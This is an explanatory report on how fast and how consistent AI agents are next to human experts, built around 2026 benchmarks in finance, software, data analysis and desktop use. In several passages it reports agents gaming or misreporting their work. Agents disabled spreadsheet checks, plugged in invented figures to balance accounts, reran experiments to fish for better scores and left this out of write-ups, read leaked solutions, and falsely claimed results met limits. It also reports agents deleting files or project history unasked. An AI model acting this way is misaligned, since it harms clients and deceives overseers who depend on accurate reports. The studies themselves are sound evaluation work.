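People can be faster than agents on very short tasks. In *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a person completed 2,910 small web tasks, such as filtering one table on a page with three similar ones, in an average of 4.8 seconds each. The fastest agent set-up took 3.7 times as long. The comparison favours the person, who did every task twice and had only the shorter attempt counted. A first-time user would have been slower, though perhaps still faster than the agents.

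### What a usable time figure states

A reader who wants to apply a time gap to their own work needs to know:

- who the people were, and whether they already knew the task, the company or the code
- whether anyone measured their hours, or only estimated them
- whether the agent's time includes waiting, and which speed of service it ran on
- whether failed attempts count, and how many runs went on at once
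- what people prepared before the agent started
- how the average was calculated
- what score each side reached in that time
- whether the figure includes reviewing and repairing the work.

For FrontierFinance, a fuller statement than "20 times faster" could read: "On ten financial models, analysts with two to three years of modelling experience averaged 18.3 hours and scored 77.2%. They were new to the tasks, had the rubric and used no plug-ins. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.97 hours, probably excluding waits for the server, and scored 70.9%. The ratio of the average times is 19 to 1. It covers every workbook, including those that needed rebuilding, but excludes time for review or repair." This still leaves out how the analysts tracked their hours.

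## Why can a fast agent produce uneven work?

Agents are fast because language models read and write quickly, but this speed doesn't help make the result correct. The consistency of the work depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, whether it detects them, and whether it has information about what the client expects.

In FrontierFinance, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 182,000 tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word), or very roughly 135,000 words, much of it code and private reasoning. It took about an hour, while a typist at 40 words a minute would need more than 50 hours to enter the same text. An analyst who builds a workbook row by row sees each number appear and has many chances to notice a strange one, but an agent that fills in the whole sheet with one long program can notice it only by checking the sheet afterward.

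### Small differences early in a run

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one partly at random, a process called *sampling*. Two runs of the same task therefore soon differ by a word. That difference can lead to a different search, source or plan, which then affects the rest of the run.

An agent's results on the same task can vary widely between sessions. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' analyses of simulated particle physics data with an expert's. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5's best session achieved 89% of the expert analysis's score, but its sessions averaged 49%.

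Random sampling of tokens causes only part of the unevenness. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) made three small models always choose the most likely token, then ran each desktop task three times. The share of tasks completed all three times rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still completed some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. The computer can also behave slightly differently each time, and even cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

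Removing all randomness wouldn't make an agent good at every task anyway. It would repeat its failures as faithfully as its successes.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, then

chance that the whole task succeeds = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. Small differences in per-step reliability could therefore explain much of the unevenness between tasks. An agent whose steps are slightly less reliable in merger models than in lender models might look poor at the first and excellent at the second.

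The formula assumes that no error is ever repaired. If the agent catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors, the chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If a task has 100 steps and each is 99% reliable, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time. Repairing nine in ten errors raises that to about 90%, the same as making a tenth as many errors.

The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the runs. Suppose instead that half of the runs start with a misunderstanding that raises the error rate to 2% per step, and the other half have no errors. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of runs succeed, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would probably have failed anyway. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar split between runs that go fine and runs that go badly wrong. It treats independent errors as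 a useful starting assumption rather than an established law.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster on long tasks than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. But as the example shows, correlation makes a flawless run more likely for the same average error rate. A more likely explanation is that later steps are harder, perhaps because the agent has more history to keep track of, or that early mistakes make later mistakes harder to repair.

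How much agents recover from their errors therefore matters a lot. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long tasks fail more because agents don't notice the first error than because errors are frequent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs and looked for the first error in each. It typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

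Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These figures show what unrepaired errors look like, but not how common they are. The study included only failed runs, so it missed any run in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and succeeded.

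An early error can also be hard to see because everything built on it is consistent with it. For example, a financial model that starts from the wrong year's revenue can still add up. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse a faulty table or assumption and fix the resulting problems without rechecking the source.

### Weak self-checking

The agent that makes a mistake usually also decides when the work is finished. Krumdick and colleagues found no meaningful self-checking by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, not even basic consistency checks. Several workbooks did include checks, but the agent had bypassed them or set them up so that they didn't work. Opus 4.6 tended to look at its spreadsheets, but this could not reveal every fault, because a typed-in number looks the same as a calculated one.

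Some of the missing checks were standard. In the physics benchmark, many of the poor analyses of the Higgs boson's mass also failed a goodness-of-fit test, which measures how well a statistical model describes the data. The agents could have used this test to detect a problem without knowing the right answer. Novák and colleagues also found that agents understated their margins of error far more often than they overstated them.

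How well agents judge their own work seems to depend on the task. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), two coding agents assessed themselves well on prediction tasks but poorly on generation tasks. This may be because predictions are usually easier to test against known outcomes.

Sometimes an agent knows about a problem and doesn't report it properly, in which case being better at spotting errors would not help. When Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training method, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores. The transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

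### Standards that the brief leaves out

A client rarely writes down everything a professional would take for granted, so an agent has to guess the rest, and it may guess differently each time. In FrontierFinance, the agent also wasn't allowed to ask about the missing details.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions for desktop tasks to spell out what counted as success. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi K2.5. The added details came from the grading scripts, so ordinary clients might not be able to write instructions as helpful.

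Feedback during the work helped more. The researchers let the agents retry a failed task up to five times, after either a bare failure message or a simulated user's explanation of what was wrong. Kimi K2.5 completed 49.6% of the tasks three times out of three with the bare message and 63.4% with the explanation.

More guidance doesn't always help. Novák and colleagues gave some agents an expert's plan for the physics analysis, but the five leading models did no better on average with it than with a shorter explanation of the physics. The plan described a method rather than the result, which the rewritten desktop instructions had described. Agents may have more trouble knowing what the finished work should look like than how to begin.

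### What went wrong in the financial models

Several of these causes probably contributed to the faults that Krumdick and colleagues found.

Both agents often put fixed values in place of formulas. This can easily happen when a Python program does the calculation itself and writes only the answer into the cell. The buyout brief explicitly required every calculation to trace back to an assumption, so an unwritten standard can't explain the fault in that task.

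One agent built about 88 hidden, unlabeled rows in white text to imitate Excel's data table function. That function recalculates a model for many combinations of assumptions, such as different purchase and sale prices. The agents had LibreOffice rather than Excel, so this one may have needed a workaround. But no professional would expect to find a workaround hidden like this, and a reviewer could easily miss it.

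The most harmful fault was probably inventing figures to make a balance sheet balance. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity, so an analyst who sees a mismatch knows that something is wrong elsewhere in the workbook. The agents often added an implausible number to close the difference, which hid the mismatch but left the original error in place.

Agents also linked forecasts to the wrong periods and combined unrelated quantities in one formula. Neither agent could correctly build circular calculations, such as the loop between interest and debt in a buyout model.

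The experts, by contrast, got the mechanics right and lost points mainly for poor judgment in their forecasts. They worked far longer than the agents, so extra time doesn't automatically improve judgment. It might do more to reduce the agents' mechanical faults, if the agents used it to check their work carefully.

### Do agents that do more work produce better work?

The four agents in FrontierFinance used very different numbers of tokens.

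| Agent | Effort setting | Tokens per task | Tokens written by the model | Hours | AI judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | extra high | 27.6 million | 182,000 | 1.0 | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 24.9 million | 209,000 | 1.3 | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 13.0 million | 128,000 | 0.7 | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | default | 3.1 million | 57,000 | 0.3 | 63.5% |

GPT-5.4 used the most tokens and scored highest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used the fewest and scored lowest. But Opus 4.6 scored within a point of Sonnet 4.6 with about half the tokens, even though Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

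Token totals are a poor measure of how carefully an agent thought, because over 98% of the tokens are input. The model rereads the history of the run at each step. If half of GPT-5.4's 302 messages per task came from the model, it read about 180,000 tokens per step. A high total therefore mostly reflects a long run with a lot of history.

Longer runs by the same model didn't clearly score higher. Across the ten tasks that people graded, the correlation between working time and score was about −0.2 for GPT-5.4 and +0.3 for Opus 4.6. With only ten tasks, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

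*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, also found no clear pattern between steps and score. Seven models each attempted 100 software tasks five times. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7% with a median of 33 steps, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% with a median of 166. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 67.3%, with a median of 160. Within each model, the correlation between steps and score was between −0.15 and +0.17.

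Comparisons between models can't show whether slowing down helps, because the models differ in other ways. A strong model may need few steps because it chooses well, and a weak one may need many because it keeps getting stuck, so the number of steps may simply reflect ability. In FrontierFinance, the models also ran at different effort settings. Even within one model, hard tasks take more steps and get lower scores, which could hide a benefit from extra work.

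*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, shows that comparing different models can give a misleading picture of how extra reasoning affects success. Across ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.70. But when the researchers raised each model's effort setting from low to high, five improved significantly, four stayed about the same and one got worse.

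### Changing only the effort

Many models have a *reasoning effort* setting, which affects how much they reason before they act and often how many steps they take. The best available test of whether slowing down helps is to change this setting while keeping the model, tasks and harness the same. In several experiments from 2026 that did this, the average score was usually higher at higher effort.

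In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which covers data work in large companies, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. The last increase, from high to extra high, added 1.9 to 11.5 points. Other models stopped improving sooner. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, scored 18.3 at low effort, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit for Kimi K3 in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* Across four benchmarks, its success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but maximum effort brought no further measurable gain. On tasks that it solved at both high and maximum effort, maximum effort cost 1.62 times as much.

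*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiment, which tested eight models. It also analyses published runs of five of them on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, and estimates how often each would succeed if it could retry once after a failure. More effort clearly helps on tasks like these. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate rose from 59.6% with both attempts at low effort to 79.9% with both at extra high, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 2.8% to 70.6%.

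But a higher score doesn't always mean the agent did the work better. On 44 tasks from another software benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra high. Some of the projects' histories still contained the official solution, which Sol read on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the histories and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. Five of the other seven models still did better at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest, and two did worse. With only 44 tasks and one run each, some of these changes are probably due to luck.

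Higher effort also led to more self-checking, but the agents didn't always check the right thing. In one task, Sol reported at its highest setting that its answer met a numerical limit, but the grading program found that it didn't. Sol's low-effort answer passed. In another, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort but deleted part of a project's history that it should have kept.

Effort can also go into the wrong activity. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the model that got worse in *CLASHarness*, falling from 13.5% to 3.0%. It repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of steps. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was assigned a task in a shared workspace that also contained a problem nobody was responsible for. It dealt with the problem in 52% of runs at the default setting but only 27% at high effort, where it wrote more but read less of the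 workspace. A manager who expects staff to point out such problems might prefer the default setting.

More effort does not remove chance either. When Sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved before. Sun and colleagues found that such losses occur about as often as expected by chance alone. A client who pays for more effort often gets better results on average, but can still get a worse result on a particular task.

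Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and trying again at the highest only if the work fails a reliable check. On the command-line tasks, this would raise Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using the highest setting. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, two attempts at extra-high effort did slightly better than one at low and one at extra-high (79.9% against 76.8%), but they cost $6.04 per task instead of $3.80. Both approaches need a way to detect failure. Automatic tests can do this for software, but checking a buyout model usually takes a person a few hours.

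## How is consistency measured, and are human experts more consistent?

Researchers measure an agent's consistency by giving it the same task several times, and have found that agents often fail tasks they are able to do. There is much less evidence about people, because experts almost never repeat a task in benchmarks. Experts do often disagree widely with one another on matters of judgment. Two studies compared experts with repeated runs of a model. The experts varied far less than the agents on a statistics task and about as much on a finance question.

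### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of completing a particular task, and each attempt is independent of the others. Two measures describe what to expect from *k* attempts:

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all tasks

pass^k = average of *p*ᵏ over all tasks

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. When *k* is 1, both equal the average success rate.

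Two hypothetical agents each succeed half the time. Agent A has a 50% chance of completing each task, while agent B always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the others.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 97% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 3% | 50% |
| Variance between tasks | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance within tasks | 0.25 | 0 |

Five attempts by agent A will almost always include a success, which is useful if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Extra attempts don't help agent B, but it reliably completes the tasks it can do.

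The last two rows apply the split between the two kinds of variation to pass-or-fail results. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and *m* is the average success rate, then

*m*(1 − *m*) = variance of *p* between tasks + average of *p*(1 − *p*) within tasks

The total is 0.25 for both agents, but it comes entirely from luck for agent A and entirely from real differences between tasks for agent B.

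Nobody knows an agent's true *p*, so researchers estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task succeeded, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts, there are 28 possible pairs, and both attempts succeeded in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 54%. (Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, and that shortcut is slightly too high on average.)

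### What repeated runs have found

| Benchmark | Agent | Attempts per task | Average success | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| APEX-Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| OSWorld | GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness | 10 | – | about 78% | about 36% |
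| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| ShellBench | average of 12 models | 3 | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| ShellBench | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

The last column can't be used to compare benchmarks, because an agent is less likely to succeed ten times in a row than three. But every row has a large gap between the last two columns. In the desktop tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 78% of the tasks and every time on 36%, so on 42% of the tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

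Gemini 3 Flash's results on APEX-Agents lie between those of the two invented agents. If it had a 24% chance of solving each task, it would have solved 89% of them at least once in eight attempts and almost none every time. Instead, it solved 13% of the tasks every time, 23% sometimes and 63% never. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same average, but Opus 4.5 solved about 11 more of the 480 tasks in all eight attempts. That difference doesn't quite fit Vidgen and colleagues' conclusion that agents differ little in consistency, which they base on the agents' ranking staying the same as the number of attempts grows.

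Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, studied repeated runs on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by scripts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 87 tasks with five runs each, the variance of scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so run-to-run variation made up 22% of the total. This variation was concentrated in the tasks that moved between pass, partial credit and fail, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.350 between runs, compared with 0.007 for the median task. Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs.

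A benchmark that ran each task once would have counted some of the other 12 as passes. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated runs on tasks with unstable results, the results tended to get worse on tasks with a recorded pass and better on tasks with a recorded failure. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, so a benchmark's total can be about right even when many of its individual results are due to luck. A demonstration that shows only an agent's successes will make the agent look better than it is.

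Measures of consistency are uncertain. In the first round of tests, Sonnet 4.6's results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of 87 tasks. In a second round, which used 50 of the same tasks and the same settings, its results varied on 46%. Chance alone would not usually produce such a large difference, so something else may have changed, such as how the model was running on the developer's servers. Newer models are inconsistent too. Over five runs of 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, each of five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, had both passes and failures on between 27% and 42% of the tasks.

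The largest set of repeated runs comes from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group. The models ran in up to five harnesses at three effort levels, with three attempts at each combination, for a total of 53,100 runs. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, its three attempts include both passes and failures with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is three times the variance within that task. For GPT-6 Astra, 26.3% of the sets of three attempts were mixed, so the average within-task variance is 0.088, or 37% of the total variance.

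Some of that variation comes from the grading. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, so a small omission changes the score from 1 to 0. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right venue, but only 152 passed, mostly because the others didn't name the files they had relied on. The AI judge was also inconsistent. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

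Models' overall scores on ShellBench barely changed between attempts, with a median standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Luck on individual tasks averages out over a whole benchmark, but it can still affect the result for a client with only one task.

### Has consistency kept up with ability?

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability. The others are robustness to changes such as a failing tool or a reworded request, predictability, and the severity of failures. They measure the consistency of results as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. They also compare the agent's actions and costs between runs.

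The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on 165 general research questions and 26 airline customer service requests. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, far less than accuracy did, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research questions. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions in every run but in a different order, and the number of tokens they used varied a lot. Most coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the request was reworded.

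Better models may still be more dependable despite these results. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.64 on this measure. If it improves to 50%, its consistency falls to 0, and it has to reach 90% to get back to 0.64. The measure is meant to be independent of ability, which makes it misleading for choosing an agent. Small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency, perhaps partly because they kept failing the same tasks.

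A client would learn more from pass^k, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all k attempts. By that measure, ability and consistency tend to rise together. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at 48.8% of tasks, which is higher than the average model's success rate on a single attempt (44.4%). The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy also rests on two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and each was run with a single harness.

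### Measuring the worst results

Neither the average nor the variance shows how bad the bad results are. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026), for example, discounts an agent's score using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), so a surprisingly good result counts against the agent as much as a surprisingly bad one. The paper found that differences between repeated runs in the same conditions were a bigger problem for most agents than changes in those conditions.

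A low percentile measures only the worst results. If an agent's 10th percentile is 40 points, one in ten of its deliverables scores 40 or less. Another measure is the average score of the worst tenth, which also reflects how far below 40 those deliverables fall.

An agent with a higher average score than another can still do worse on its weakest results. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents on 62 tasks. When efficiency was left out of the score, DSH scored 3.19% higher than OpenClaw on average but lower at the 10th percentile. DSH did better at finding facts and at time-sensitive research, while OpenClaw did better on the six open-ended tasks (78.6 against 70.7 for quality of work), which may partly explain why DSH led only on average. A firm might prefer OpenClaw if avoiding bad reports matters more to it than a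 slightly better average.

That evidence is weak, because the 10th percentile of 62 scores depends on about six tasks. Tian and colleagues also compared each agent's worst tasks, which may differ between agents. They had only one result per agent on each task, so the percentiles can't show whether a low score would recur.

For rare disasters, a better measure is the chance of at least one in *n* tasks. If each task has a chance *q* of disaster, then

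chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of the 36 APEX-Agents runs in which an agent deleted files without being asked. That was about 0.55% of its runs. At that rate, a firm that gave it 126 tasks would have an even chance of at least one deletion. Three other models deleted nothing in 3,840 runs each, but their true rates could still be nearly 0.1%.

### How much do experts differ?

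A *noise audit* measures consistency by having several professionals judge the same cases independently. It tests the usual assumption among employers that it doesn't much matter which of their qualified staff handles a case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes one in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, in which underwriters at a large insurance company put dollar values on the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters picked at random to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was 55% on five cases, according to getAbstract's *You've Got a "Noise" Problem and You Don't Even Know It*. Measured against the average of the two prices, a 55% difference means, for example, that one underwriter asks for $10,000 and another for about $17,600.

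Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use this audit in their book *Noise* (2021), which collects similar findings from other professions. In a study of criminal sentencing described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Managers seldom know about such differences. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median guess among 828 senior executives was that expert judgments vary by 10%, but the real variation can be four to five times that.

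The book separates three kinds of noise, and each has a counterpart among agents.

| Kind of noise | Among people | Among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One underwriter sets higher prices than another across the board | One model scores higher than another across the board |
| Pattern | Two underwriters disagree about which cases are riskier | Two models are good at different tasks |
| Occasion | An underwriter prices the same case differently on another day | A model gets a different result in another run |

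According to a review on Econlib, the book's view is that pattern noise is the largest kind in many systems. The insurance audit measured all three kinds together, so it can't show how consistent any single underwriter is. Separate evidence of occasion noise comes from a study, cited by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in which software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

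These figures can't be compared directly with an agent's run-to-run variation. A price that is 55% higher is a different answer, but two financial models with different forecasts can earn the same rubric score. Underwriting and sentencing also leave a lot to judgment, and experts differ much less when the instructions specify nearly everything. For *QuantEval* (2026), four experts each programmed the same trading strategies from written specifications. All of their programs ran, and the least accurate expert's average error on returns was only about 1.5 times the most accurate expert's.

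Data analysis often falls between these extremes. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites two well-known studies of human analysts. In one, 29 teams used the same soccer data to test the same hypothesis and disagreed about the size of the effect and whether it was statistically significant. In the other, 73 teams tested a hypothesis about social policy and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

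### Experts and repeated runs on the same problem

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, found that experts varied far less than a frontier model. They used a 2016 statistics competition in which nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. The organisers generated the data, so they knew the true effects. Each team wrote one program from a description of the data, without seeing the data itself. Ten years later, Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and collected 20 independent programs.

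Three of the 20 programs didn't run, and five more produced absurd estimates. Two of those five had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, whereas an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would count as large. The standard deviation of the typical errors was 0.029 for the experts and 58 billion for the model.

The 58 billion figure is a poor guide to an ordinary run, because the two worst runs account for almost all of it, and without them it is 709. The number of unusable programs, 8 of the 20, is more informative. Another eight used a ready-made package for a method called causal forests, and their errors were similar to those of middle-ranking human entries. All five absurd results came from programs that tried to build a weighting method from scratch. The choice of method therefore explains much of the inconsistency, and an instruction to use established packages might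 have prevented most of it.

The experts' entries also varied in quality. Each entry had to include a margin of uncertainty around every estimate, and the ranges in two human entries averaged about five and six standard deviations wide, which is too wide to be useful.

This compares the spread between teams with the spread between runs of one model, which are different rows of the table above. The mismatch doesn't weaken the result much, because the spread between teams includes each team's own inconsistency as well as the differences between teams. If that total is small, each part is probably small too.

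Selection is a bigger problem, because the teams chose to enter a competition in their own speciality, and a team whose program crashed could repair it or stay out. The model's programs look more like first drafts, since a trial run would have exposed the three that crashed. The experts' results show how consistent specialists are when they submit finished work, which is what clients normally receive. A fair test would also let the agent test its program on made-up data before submitting. The study covers one problem, and several newer models have replaced the one it tested.

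*When AI Analysts Disagree* reports a different result in finance, where AI agents disagreed with one another about as much as human research teams had. In the earlier human study, 164 teams tested six hypotheses about how well a market works, and the spread in their answers was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. In the new study, 150 copies of the agent Claude Code tested six hypotheses about market quality on trading data for a large US stock fund from 2015 to 2024.

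Other studies also find that agents often get different results when they repeat a data analysis. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, made 480 data analysis attempts with six models and found considerable variation even when the model, instructions and settings were the same. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs often gave opposite answers on whether the data supported a hypothesis.

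The statistics and finance results probably differ because of the problems themselves. The competition problems had correct answers and established methods, so good statisticians got similar results. The finance hypotheses allow several defensible ways of measuring the same thing, so results varied among both people and agents. If this is right, experts' advantage in consistency should be largest on work with a definite answer that is easy to get badly wrong. But two studies with different models and methods aren't enough to establish that.

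### Why most benchmarks can't answer the question

To measure how consistent an expert is, a benchmark has to give that expert the same task more than once. Neither FrontierFinance nor Mercor's accounting study did this. The experts' steadier scores in FrontierFinance therefore don't show how steady any one of them is. The accountants' scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, but any one accountant might still get nearly the same score every time. In APEX-Agents, experts redid a fifth of the tasks, but they hadn't worked on those tasks before, so the repeats don't measure an individual expert's consistency either.

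Repeating a task is much harder with people than with agents. An agent starts each run with no memory of the last one, whereas an analyst who has spent 18 hours on a financial model will remember the answer. A researcher could wait several weeks and change the company's name and figures, but the second version might be slightly easier or harder. Repeat runs would also be expensive, since doing the ten shared FrontierFinance tasks once more would take the experts about 180 more hours.

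A good design would have several experts and several models each do every task at least twice. The researcher could then check whether repeated attempts vary more for experts or for models, and whether experts differ from one another more than models do. Short tasks, such as pricing a policy or checking an invoice, would cost less and make it easier to hide the repeats among other cases. The results might not carry over to long projects, where people have more time to notice their own mistakes.

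### Errors that every copy shares

Repeated runs can reveal an agent's random errors, but not the errors it makes every time. The same applies to averaging. Suppose *n* analysts each estimate the same number, their errors have a variance of σ², and the correlation between any two analysts' errors is *r*. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

Averaging nine estimates reduces the typical error by two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by only about a quarter if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging even a million estimates would reduce the typical error by only about 29%.

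Copies of one model probably share more errors than different people do. The agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* disagreed with each other as much as the human teams did, but they chose from a narrower set of methods and did not try some of the teams' approaches. In the statistics competition, none of the 20 programs used Bayesian additive regression trees, a family of methods that Perrett and colleagues describe as consistently among the best for this problem. Running the model another 20 times might not have produced a program that used them either.

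Getting a second opinion from another company's model doesn't always help. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from six companies on industrial data analysis. At certain points, the agent had to decide whether its data were good enough to continue. On average, the models decided correctly 92% of the time when the data were good enough but 19% of the time when they weren't, with no model above 25% in the second case. In many of the cases with inadequate data, the agent correctly reported the problem but continued anyway. Another of these models would usually have made the same mistake. No human experts did these tasks, so it's unclear how often people would make it too.

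One way to look for errors that an agent's runs share is to give it data with no relationships to find. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on each of 11 datasets, and another 100 times on copies whose columns they had shuffled to destroy any relationships. On a dataset about schools, the agent leaned towards "yes" on average, but its answers were not good evidence because they overlapped too much with those it gave for the shuffled copy.

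Whether shared errors matter more than scattered ones depends on how a firm uses the work. If each job is done once and nobody compares the results, the expected number of bad deliverables is the same either way. Scattered errors don't cancel out in that case. For example, an insurer loses customers when one price is too high and loses money on claims when another is too low. Shared errors do more damage when a firm relies on repeated runs as a check, or gives the same model thousands of similar cases, since one misunderstanding could affect them all.

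On the other hand, someone who finds a shared error may be able to correct it everywhere with one instruction. Peng and colleagues tried this by telling the agents they were allowed to stop. One agent's correct decisions rose from 23% to 79% on bad data but fell from 82% to 67% on good data. The other 12 agents still made the right decision on bad data less than half the time.

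## Can one tell in advance which tasks an agent will do badly?

Firms can predict only roughly which tasks an agent will do badly, which makes it hard to know which ones to keep for their staff. Researchers have tried to predict failure from how long the task takes a person, how difficult it is, what kind of work it is, how another model did on it, and how confident the agent is. The kind of work seems to help most, provided it is narrowly defined. The time a task takes a person predicts failure fairly well in software but barely at all in many other jobs. An agent's confidence, at least as researchers have measured it, comes too late to help decide whether to give it the task, but it can help someone decide what to check.

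### How long the task takes a person

The best-known attempt to predict success from a task's length is METR's *time horizon*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

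METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times as the lengths of the tasks. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The stricter *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

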